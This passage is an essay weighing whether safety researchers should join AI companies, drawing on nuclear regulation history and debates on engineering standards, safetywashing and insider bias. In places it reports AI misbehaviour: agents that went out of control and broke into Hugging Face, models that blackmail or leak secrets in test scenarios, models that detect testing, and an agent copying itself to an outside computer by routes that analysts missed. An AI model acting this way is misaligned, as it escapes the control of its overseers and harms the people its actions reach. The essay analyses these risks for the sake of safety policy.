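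Bridenbaugh had worried that an accident could put more stress on one type of General Electric containment than its designers had allowed for. Utilities later strengthened these containments, but the industry was already studying the problem when he resigned, and he had managed that work. The strengthening is therefore at least as much evidence for the influence of his work inside the industry as for the influence of his resignation.

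### A separate regulator

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. Critics had compared letting the AEC both develop and regulate reactors to letting a fox guard a henhouse. But President Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo because he wanted reactors licensed faster. Opponents had damaged the AEC's reputation, but to break it up they needed the support of people who wanted more nuclear power. The new regulator could decide safety questions without answering to officials who were developing reactors. It also inherited the AEC's staff and unresolved problems, and Pollard's complaint a year later suggests that the AEC's habits continued at the NRC.

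In November 1974 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club told the AEC that its draft study of reactor accidents seriously underestimated the danger, as Gruss (1974) reported in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*. The final version found that the risk was very small compared with the risks from fires, dam failures and air crashes. Experts inside and outside the NRC criticised it, and in January 1979 the agency withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

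Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the control panel was confusing, and the operators reduced the emergency flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. Both sides in the 1972 hearings had concentrated on breaks in large pipes and had given much less thought to small leaks that operators might misunderstand.

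In September 1977, the kind of valve that later stuck at Three Mile Island also stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed emergency cooling analysis at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He wanted the company to send operators new instructions, but it had still not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later.

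After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened operator training and licensing, put at least two resident inspectors at every site, and set up an office to study what went wrong at working plants. In 1979, utilities created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit each plant, grade it and report in confidence to the company's chief executive. They cannot shut a plant, but chief executives learn how their competitors scored, and poor grades can raise a company's insurance premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one plant could ruin every company in the industry.

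The institute was less effective without the regulator's help. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressured the utility's board, and the top executives left.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. The improvement had many causes, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the reforms simply made plants less productive.

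### Why utilities stopped building

American utilities ordered no reactors for about thirty years after 1978 and cancelled more than a hundred that they had already ordered. Reactors had become much more expensive to build. The NRC's history compares two plants in New England. Yankee Rowe cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts and received its operating licence in 1960, four years after its owners applied to build it. Seabrook cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, and its licence took seventeen years. Per unit of capacity, Seabrook cost about 23 times as much, or more than five times as much after adjusting for inflation.

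Opponents caused some of the delay, and a utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 10% for an unfinished plant paid $200 million in interest for each year of delay. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles of each plant, which gave state governments a way to obstruct licensing. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to operate the finished plant commercially. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, but the NRC accepted plans written by the utility alone, and the plant opened.

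But new orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast and borrowing became expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined five decades of costs and found that expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Rules that changed during construction may have caused some of the extra supervision, so regulators may still be partly to blame for that expense.

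*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose much more slowly in France than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. Rising costs were therefore not inevitable, but the strength of opposition was not the only difference between these countries and the United States. France and South Korea each had a dominant utility that repeatedly built similar reactors, while dozens of American utilities ordered different designs.

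In an essay written around the time of Three Mile Island, Weinberg suggested that the industry might have avoided many of its troubles by building all its reactors at perhaps 25 remote sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists had first objected to the reactor near Boston partly because it was so close to the city.

### Coal as the alternative

Nuclear power competed mainly with coal, which also kills people. In a passage reproduced in *Weinberg on Nuclear Safety* (Kearney, 2010), Weinberg criticised environmentalists for preferring fossil fuels. He cited the economist Lester Lave's estimate that coal mining alone did twelve times as much damage per kilowatt-hour as nuclear energy.

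Air pollution from burning coal does far more harm than mining it. *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 2.8 for gas and 0.05 for nuclear power. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 70% of capacity produces about 6 terawatt-hours a year. A coal plant producing the same amount would kill roughly 150 people a year. To be as deadly, a reactor would need to have an accident that killed 10,000 people about once every 67 years. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without such an accident.

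Kharecha and Hansen (2013) applied similar figures worldwide and estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all the electricity. That assumption is too strong for many cancelled American plants. Utilities cancelled some when the expected customers did not appear, so no coal plant was needed in their place. Still, electricity from coal nearly doubled in the United States between 1973 and 1990, and more reactors would probably have displaced some of it.

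The Tennessee Valley provides more direct evidence. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority closed two large nuclear plants over safety problems, and its coal plants replaced their output. Severnini (2017) found that particle pollution rose in the counties with those coal plants, and that average birth weight fell by about 5% in the places most affected. Regulators and campaigners who demand a shutdown are rarely held responsible for this kind of harm, because nobody can identify the individual victims.

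These deaths count against halting reactors much more than against making them safer. The 2,200°F limit, resident inspectors and better training left plants running, and may have prevented an accident that would have closed many of them. Opponents who wanted a complete halt needed to ask what would replace nuclear power. In *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?*, Ford still questions whether a nuclear revival is desirable when wind and sunlight can supply electricity without such dangers. In the 1970s, utilities could not yet buy wind or solar power on a large scale.

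### What insiders and opponents gave each other

Opponents sometimes won without help from insiders. In the late 1960s they objected that power stations were warming rivers and harming fish, and outsiders could easily measure the warming themselves. By 1971 most nuclear plants planned or under construction on inland waters included cooling towers or ponds. In July 1971 environmentalists used good lawyers and the text of a new law on environmental reviews to persuade a federal court that the AEC was ignoring that law, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland.

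Outside critics needed insiders more when the AEC held the evidence. Two scientists at its Livermore laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, argued in 1969 that the permitted releases of radiation could cause many thousands of cancers a year. Most specialists thought they had greatly exaggerated the danger, but their position at the laboratory gave their claims special credibility. In 1971 the AEC proposed to cut the permitted releases about a hundredfold. Kendall and Ford could publicise the Idaho tests of emergency cooling by themselves. But Kendall admitted that when they wrote their first report he was unsure of even basic differences between the two main types of reactor. The AEC could have dismissed him and Ford as amateurs if they had not had the memos and the Oak Ridge witnesses to support them.

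Insiders had made some progress before the opponents arrived. In 1966 the AEC's advisory committee persuaded it to study core melting, and the AEC wrote its interim criteria before the Union of Concerned Scientists published anything. But the committee had been asking for realistic safety tests since 1966, with little success, and Colmar had known about weaknesses in the cooling systems since February 1970. Moving safety research out of Shaw's control took public hearings, bad headlines and a new chair. Dunn's warning stayed inside his company and had no such help.

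This cooperation depended on American law. Civilian reactor research was not secret, citizens could demand a hearing and cross-examine officials, and Cherry could threaten to use the Freedom of Information Act. The cooperation was also cheap, as Kendall and Ford had spent only about $200,000 by the time of the 1974 account and had raised a substantial part of that themselves.

Cottrell and Rittenhouse asked for better experiments, and Weinberg believed that humanity needed nuclear energy to avoid disaster, but the coalition they helped included people who wanted to stop nuclear power altogether. An insider who gives opponents evidence of a flaw cannot control whether they use it to get the flaw fixed or the plant cancelled.

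## Does the comparison with nuclear engineering hold for AI?

Advocates of joining AI companies often argue that engineers inside the nuclear and aviation industries made reactors and airliners safe. They argue that AI is similar in the ways that matter, and that safety experts should therefore work inside AI companies.

The historical account is only partly right. Sandia's engineers invented the strong link, but senators and journalists helped get an old missile off alert, and it took public hearings to change who controlled reactor safety research. Aviation also depends on outsiders, because a government agency has to certify an airliner's design before passengers can fly in it. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the American regulator delegated much of that review to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the regulator then grounded the model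 for 20 months.

The comparison between AI and nuclear engineering combines a claim about methods with a claim about careers, and either could be true without the other. If nuclear engineers' methods work for AI, a regulator could impose them on the companies without any AI safety researcher taking a job there. If the methods don't work, somebody has to invent new ones, and company staff with access to the newest models may be in the best position to do it.

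### Engineering methods

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that if AI developers adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, "we'll get there", and that people worried about extinction were very foolish to reject those practices. In 2022 he called for a specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, of how a model should behave in each kind of use and how much error is acceptable.

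The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Byrnes used to be a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He does not call himself an expert on their methods, but he saw them at close range. The main steps are these:

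1. Engineers know what the device should do in every situation that matters. A sensor might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds, within a stated error. AI developers can be this precise about a narrow job, such as writing a proof that another program checks, but not about running a company.
2. They know the environment, including the temperatures, loads and attacks the device has to withstand. An AI company can control a test computer, but it cannot list everything an agent will meet on the open internet.
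3. They understand the parts well enough to calculate how the whole device will perform and what will happen if a part fails. Nobody can do this for a large AI model. Developers can forecast how well a bigger model will predict text, but they cannot calculate whether it will deceive its users.
4. They shake, heat and irradiate the device and compare the measurements with their calculations. A mismatch exposes something they have overlooked. AI companies run many tests but seldom have a calculated result to compare them with, and some models can tell when someone is testing them.
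5. They run realistic trials at full scale. A company can do this with a chatbot by releasing it to a few users. It cannot safely do it with an AI that might be able to seize power, because a failed trial could itself be the catastrophe.

Engineers can sometimes do without a full-scale trial. Nobody could reproduce the sun's atmosphere on Earth, but the probe's instrument worked on its first pass through it because its builders had good calculations and had tested the instrument against heat and radiation separately. AI developers lack such calculations, so they rely more on trials, which become harder to justify as the possible damage grows.

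Byrnes illustrates the first step with an artificial Jeff Bezos. An AI that could found and run a company as well as Bezos might earn its owner $250 billion. But nobody could have told Bezos in 1994 how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not yet exist. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do work that its owner could not specify in advance.

Byrnes still agrees with Achiam that the standards of other industries matter for AI. Like the probe, an AI that acts freely across the world may have to work the first time, so he regards the steps as a bare minimum, though he admits that he does not know how to carry them out for AGI. He suspects that a useful specification would describe an AI's motives more than its actions, an approach closer to Carlsmith's work on Claude's character than to Achiam's long document. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability,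 culture or time to do such engineering, and thinks they are nowhere near meeting other industries' standards.

Reactor engineers also skipped steps, since the Atomic Energy Commission licensed large reactors before anyone had tested their emergency cooling at full size. But the engineers could at least calculate how much heat the fuel would produce, and they had a containment building that might hold if the cooling failed.

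### Specifying what must not happen

A common objection to Byrnes is that developers need only specify what an AI must not do, as the law does for people. Byrnes answers that a clever AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, however long, if it obeys only the letter of the list. An AI that obeys the spirit would need only one line telling it not to do bad things. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably does either.

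A commenter on the essay suggested using the methods of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst using her approach starts with an outcome to prevent, finds the conditions in which it could happen, and designs the system to avoid them. For example, if lightning would destroy a machine, the condition to avoid is being outdoors in a thunderstorm, and the analyst doesn't need to predict where lightning will strike.

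Suppose a company wants to prevent an AI agent from copying itself to an outside computer. The agent could do this if it had both an internet connection and access to the file that contains the model, so the company can try to ensure that no agent ever has both, whatever its motives. Byrnes's answer does not fully address this proposal, because it concerns rules that the AI must choose to obey, whereas the surrounding system enforces this one. However, a capable agent, unlike lightning, might look for and find a route that the analysts missed.

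Another commenter proposed making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to testing a car at low speed on a warm, dry indoor track. The car might work 99.99% of the time there but hardly ever at high speed in cold rain. Language models can be very reliable in familiar situations, but nobody has built one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.

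Engineers also build reliable systems from unreliable parts, as Sandia did by pairing strong links of different designs. If three copies of an AI model checked every risky action, and each missed one dangerous action in 1,000, all three would miss only one in a billion, provided their mistakes were independent. But copies of one model probably share blind spots. If a shared blind spot made all three miss one dangerous action in 10,000, the failure rate would be about 100,000 times higher.

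Nuclear regulators use such figures in probabilistic risk assessment, which rates each possible failure by its likelihood and its consequences. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, explains that engineers often round the likelihoods to 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on. Such rough figures don't require good data, though an analyst still needs a reason to write 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10. For a pump, the reason can be the record of thousands of similar pumps, but no such record exists for AI that is more capable than its makers.

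Achiam's position is stronger for the AI that companies sell today. *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* points out that safety engineers in most industries identify hazards, remove the ones they can and make the rest less likely, without guaranteeing that accidents will never happen. A company can do the same for an agent that handles customers' email, and it can investigate near misses without a theory of the agent's motives. But a commenter with experience of large computing systems warned that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more than the last, partly because developers have to give up features and release changes more slowly.

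### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson came to believe that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants, and resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the company's preparedness framework (its policy on dangerous capabilities) and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

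OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson objected that this guarantees periodic failures that grow as the models become more capable. His examples included a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe. He wrote that AI companies do not know how to do this, "but other people do".

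Much of what Robinson asked for concerns staffing, planning and backup systems. A company could hire people who have run reactors and start this work immediately, without first solving Byrnes's problem. If Robinson is right, the advice to join AI companies may apply better to experienced nuclear and aviation engineers than to AI researchers.

His own experience is a reason not to expect too much from insiders. He wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for a different culture, but he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time even to consider large changes. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the company.

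This is one employee's account, and someone with power over launches might have achieved more than the person in charge of the reports. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model after it failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A spokesperson said that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company can therefore stop a launch, but it chooses both the tests and how to respond when a model fails them.

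### Careers in reactors, weapons and AI

Even if every engineering method worked for AI, an insider's prospects would still depend on what happens when colleagues ignore a warning and on whether anyone can repair the damage.

| | Power reactors | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts understand the hazard? | Mostly | Mostly, though fires and crashes are hard to predict | Poorly, especially an AI's motives |
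| Can an independent body refuse a licence? | Yes | No, though one government department can sometimes block another | Not before release, in the EU or the United States |
| Is there a limit to the worst accident? | Yes, though it is severe | For one explosion, but not for a war it might start | Experts disagree, and some fear extinction |
| Can people correct errors afterwards? | Usually | In a design, but not after an explosion | Often today, but perhaps not after a loss of control |
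| Does safety sell? | Yes, because one accident hurts the whole industry | Seldom, if it reduces performance | Yes, if it also makes the product more useful |

The experts at the 1972 hearings disagreed about whether emergency water would reach a reactor's core in time, but they agreed that the fuel would melt if it did not. AI researchers disagree about whether the main danger, a highly capable system turning against people, is likely at all. This makes an insider's job harder, because an AI researcher may have only a worrying test result that colleagues interpret differently, whereas Spray could show visitors a burnt circuit board.

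A power company needs a licence before it can build or run an American reactor. The European Union's AI Act already imposes some safety duties, as Actu Alt Plus' *David Robinson quitte OpenAI et dénonce une culture cassée* (2026) noted, but developers of the most capable models do not need permission to release them. They have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers resemble a recall more than a licence. The Act also exempts much of the research and testing that companies do before a model goes on the market, the stage at which OpenAI's agents went out of control.

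The United States relies on weaker measures. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not make them wait for approval. Around the time Robinson resigned, AI executives met President Trump and signed a pledge to introduce more safety controls. Bot Mutiny notes that the pledge is not binding.

Nuclear licensing can also weaken, partly under pressure from AI's demand for electricity. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises proposals to use generative AI to speed up licensing. According to The New Republic, some critics see Trump's changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

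Reactor accidents have killed far fewer people than an AI catastrophe might. Chernobyl, the worst, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and an international group of experts estimated in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. The nuclear industry could survive such an accident and learn from it. Even the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, treats an AI catastrophe as a serious possibility. It praised the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for doing so when he joined its board, and said developers must prepare before their systems become more dangerous. If people might not recover from the first major AI accident, the industry cannot rely on learning from accidents as the builders of reactors and airliners did.

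Some AI errors are easier to correct than nuclear ones. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, whereas Peurifoy needed more than fifteen years to get SRAM-A off alert. But a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall other people's copies. Gradual releases may also give false comfort. Byrnes compares them to checking whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful. Even if the smaller bombs did not ignite it, that would not show that the full-strength bomb was safe.

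Commercial pressure helped reactor safety because each company had reason to fear an accident at another company's plant. An essay quoted by Gruber (2026) blames the cancellation of many American reactors on the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and on the industry's earlier failure to win public trust. It overstates the accidents' role, since new orders had collapsed before either one, but companies did fear such accidents. An AI company has a similar reason to avoid a public scandal. It also profits from making models that follow instructions, but customers cannot easily tell whether a model would stay safe in a new kind of situation.

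Because of these differences, an AI insider may matter more than a reactor engineer but has less support. When no regulator has to approve a launch, a company's own reviewers may be the last people who can prevent a disaster. If their managers overrule them, they have nowhere comparable to appeal. Insiders may also need outside technical help. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had just dismissed, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff see risks before anyone else but rely on outside experts to work out how to address them. Kendall could use Oak Ridge's data because civilian reactor research was not secret, but an AI researcher who shares comparable data may lose their job.

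### How the choice of comparison affects the answer

People who compare AI to airliners, which kill people only when something goes wrong, have almost decided in favour of joining its builders before considering the arguments, while those who compare it to oil, as Alexander did in 2022, will lean against joining. An oil company's safety engineers can prevent spills, but they can't prevent the warming caused by normal use of the fuel.

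Comparing AI with the atomic bomb project suggests a race against a rival. That gives reasons to hurry if the reader has 1939 in mind, but by late 1944 scientists were staying on the project after their reason for joining had gone. The comparison can also distract from the question of whether to build a technology at all. An essay from the venture capital firm a16z imagines a private company, McBombalds, with two atomic bombs in stock. A buyer wants to use them against Japan, but Oppenheimer explains that he and the board are not comfortable with attacks on cities. Readers of this story are more likely to ask who should control such a weapon than whether the company should have built it.

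The right comparison depends on the danger. An agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake resembles a faulty aircraft part, and an engineer inside the company can fix it. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen raises a problem more like the spread of nuclear weapons, where an insider can add safeguards but cannot control what other developers publish. If AI puts millions of people out of work, the harm comes from the product's success, as with oil, and a safety team can do little about it. An AI that deliberately works against its operators resembles none of these technologies, because a reactor does not search for weaknesses in its containment.

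Reactors and airliners are also favorable examples, because people choose them knowing that they became much safer. Asbestos companies employed doctors who knew the dust harmed workers, but those doctors did not make the product safe. Anyone who considers only the industries that improved will overestimate what insiders can do.

The engineer with a job offer can avoid some of this bias by identifying the fact the comparison depends on and checking whether it holds at the company. If the nuclear example is appealing because someone like Rickover could keep a submarine in port, the engineer needs to know who at the AI company can stop a release, and whether that person has ever done so.

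## The costs of joining

An engineer who finds that someone at the company really can stop a release still has to weigh the three side effects of joining in premise 5: faster development of the technology, added credibility for the company and changes in the engineer's own judgement.

### Safety work that sells the product

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. He defended this work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI all involve training a model on people's judgements of its actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an action and a model might behave well only until it could overpower them. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought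 human judgements were too expensive to use. Christiano wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study how it failed and build better methods on it.

He did not think this had sped up AI much, because developers could have made models nearly as useful by training them to imitate good answers, and somebody would have developed RLHF before long. He thought that avoiding RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt. He compared avoiding it to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against them. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a per cent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

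OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He said it had also started a race between Google and Microsoft, both of which he considered much less careful than the companies then in the lead. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

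By the end, the two men disagreed less than they had at the start. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI closer by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards human-level AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks.

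Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, Sydney was rough evidence that a chatbot needed RLHF to be fit to sell. But others thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

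Christiano's point that someone else would have developed RLHF raises the symmetry problem, since it also reduces his credit for the method's benefits. He came close to saying so. The argument against his impact that he found most compelling was that the more advanced safety methods he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well on models as small as GPT-3. He had underestimated the size they needed by a factor of about a hundred, so safety researchers could have worked on something else until others developed RLHF. He also saw a stronger case against the safety-minded people who had helped to train large language models.

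### Do safety tests measure safety?

An insider could try to limit acceleration by choosing projects that make a model safer without making it more powerful. That requires tests that measure safety separately from capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score that combined its results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test, where 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical.

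Models' general capability had a correlation of 82% with their scores on a test of ethical knowledge and 81% with their scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, are correlated about as strongly. A company can therefore report progress on such a safety test just by training a bigger model. But more capable models tended to do worse on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear (a correlation of −67%).

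Newer research has also found that some safety tests partly measure capability, while others measure something distinct. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. In one question from a well-known bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The passage doesn't give enough information to answer, so a model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may just reason badly. Models' rankings on this test were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. It is often the only bias test that developers report when they release a model. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests did measure something distinct from capability, although the models that did best on them also tended to refuse harmless requests.

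For AI agents, capability and safety seem to be largely separate. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that models with more knowledge completed more retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were, if anything, more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). The correlation with safety weakened to −0.16 when they added more models. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reported that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would have.

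So a safety team can find work that would still be needed with the next, larger model. But these correlations cannot show whether the work also speeds up AI, because they compare models' scores and leave out sales. For example, a bank will be more willing to buy a model that reliably refuses to help criminals, even if the model knows no more than its predecessor.

### Lent credibility

The campaigner Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety researchers, however good their research is, help an AI company look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

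Ellen also blames the organisations that recommend such jobs. 80,000 Hours advertised posts at AI companies on its job board, including product engineering and IT support, and told readers it had handpicked the posts to help solve the world's most pressing problems. Ellen complained that people could click straight through to an application without seeing the organisation's warnings about these companies. 80,000 Hours removed one of the posts he objected to, but replied that working at an AI company, even in a role unrelated to safety, could be the best next step for some of its readers.

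Some of the evidence for Ellen's mechanism comes from people who chose to work at Anthropic. Amodei says the company's responsible practices attract staff. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably gained credibility with safety-minded people and investors by seeming reluctant to push the frontier, though it later did so. In *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, Ellen recalls that when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, leading figures in AI safety urged engineers to apply and billionaire allies invested. The company has since turned to selling its models, including to the military. These accounts show that a reputation for safety can help a company start and hire. Its effect on customers may be small, since OpenAI kept growing after many of its safety staff had left.

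Taken alone, the argument implies that AI companies would do less harm if they spent less on safety, because they would have less to boast about. Hardly anyone would say this of an airline. Ellen comes close to accepting it for AI, writing that he would prefer less talented, "sketchy-looking" people to take these jobs. His position is consistent because he thinks the research is bound to fail. He argues that engineers add new ways for a model to interact with the world faster than safety researchers can learn to contain them. If he is right, safety work earns the company trust without benefiting the public. But if it prevents even some accidents, the accidents prevented have to be weighed against the harm done by misplaced trust.

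One commenter replied that if safety-minded candidates declined, the company would hire replacements and advertise its safety almost as convincingly. Ellen answered that people should not treat this as a purely individual choice. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the jobs and explained why, the public would learn something it cannot learn from one person's refusal. Ellen's argument is the policy objection again, applied to endorsements instead of labour.

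The insider can also reduce this harm by telling the public how much trust the company deserves. To do so, the insider must be free to speak and still able to judge the company clearly.

### Changed judgement

Before he started work at Anthropic, Carlsmith had the impression that he worried substantially more about AI turning against people than the typical employee there. People who trust a company are more likely to apply to it, and people who lose faith in it are more likely to leave. Either kind of selection would produce a confident staff even if working there made nobody less worried, so such a gap does not show that working at an AI company makes people complacent.

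The evidence of selection is fairly direct. Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because its attitudes were closer to his own, while Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh all resigned after coming to disagree with their employers. The evidence that working at a company changes people's views is mostly testimony. Zarkesh noticed only after leaving how motivated his reasoning had been. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that colleagues can change a newcomer's mind by influence instead of argument. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. A researcher could separate selection from change by asking the same people about the danger before they joined, a year later and after they left. Even then, some of those who became less worried might have done so because they learned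 something true.

Pay gives insiders a reason to see things as the company does. They usually receive part of it in shares that they keep only if they stay for a set time, and some stay longer than they think they should. An engineer with $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 if a delay cut the share price by 5%, which is a reason not to recommend the delay.

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee wrote that the value of their shares had never consciously entered their mind when they argued internally for something commercially costly. Another commenter replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought that colleagues, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge were much stronger sources of bias than money.

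People at independent groups face some of the same social pressure. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers at their own workplace or at a frontier company. Evaluators, grant-makers and company staff live in the same few cities, and a handful of ideas can come to dominate their research. An engineer who turns down Anthropic for a nonprofit in Berkeley doesn't receive the company's shares but may still belong to the same social circle as its staff.

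Companies can also affect what insiders say without changing what they believe. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for anything unflattering. Researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its drawbacks. If so, outsiders who read only the published papers will underestimate how worried the staff are.

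Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. According to 80,000 Hours, people who signed could not criticise the company or even reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI stopped after a public outcry. Anthropic once had similar secret agreements and has also given them up. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could not tell from a former employee's silence whether that person had been satisfied. The agreements also made resignation a weaker threat, because people who signed could not explain why they had left.

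### Carlsmith's decision

Carlsmith's essay of November 2025 is the most careful defence of joining by someone who accepts most of these objections. He began with the objection that his work on Claude's rules of conduct might not matter, because most of the danger comes from AI that would disobey even well-written rules. He gave this some weight, but thought that an AI could also cause a catastrophe by following instructions too literally. He also thought that the content of the rules might affect how hard it is to make an AI obey them, and that his training in philosophy suited him to the work.

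He then asked whether Anthropic does more harm than good. The AI industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he warned that this comparison can mislead unless one also imagines what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He rejected the argument that Anthropic should stop because it would want every developer to stop, since some competitors say they would carry on whatever anyone else did.

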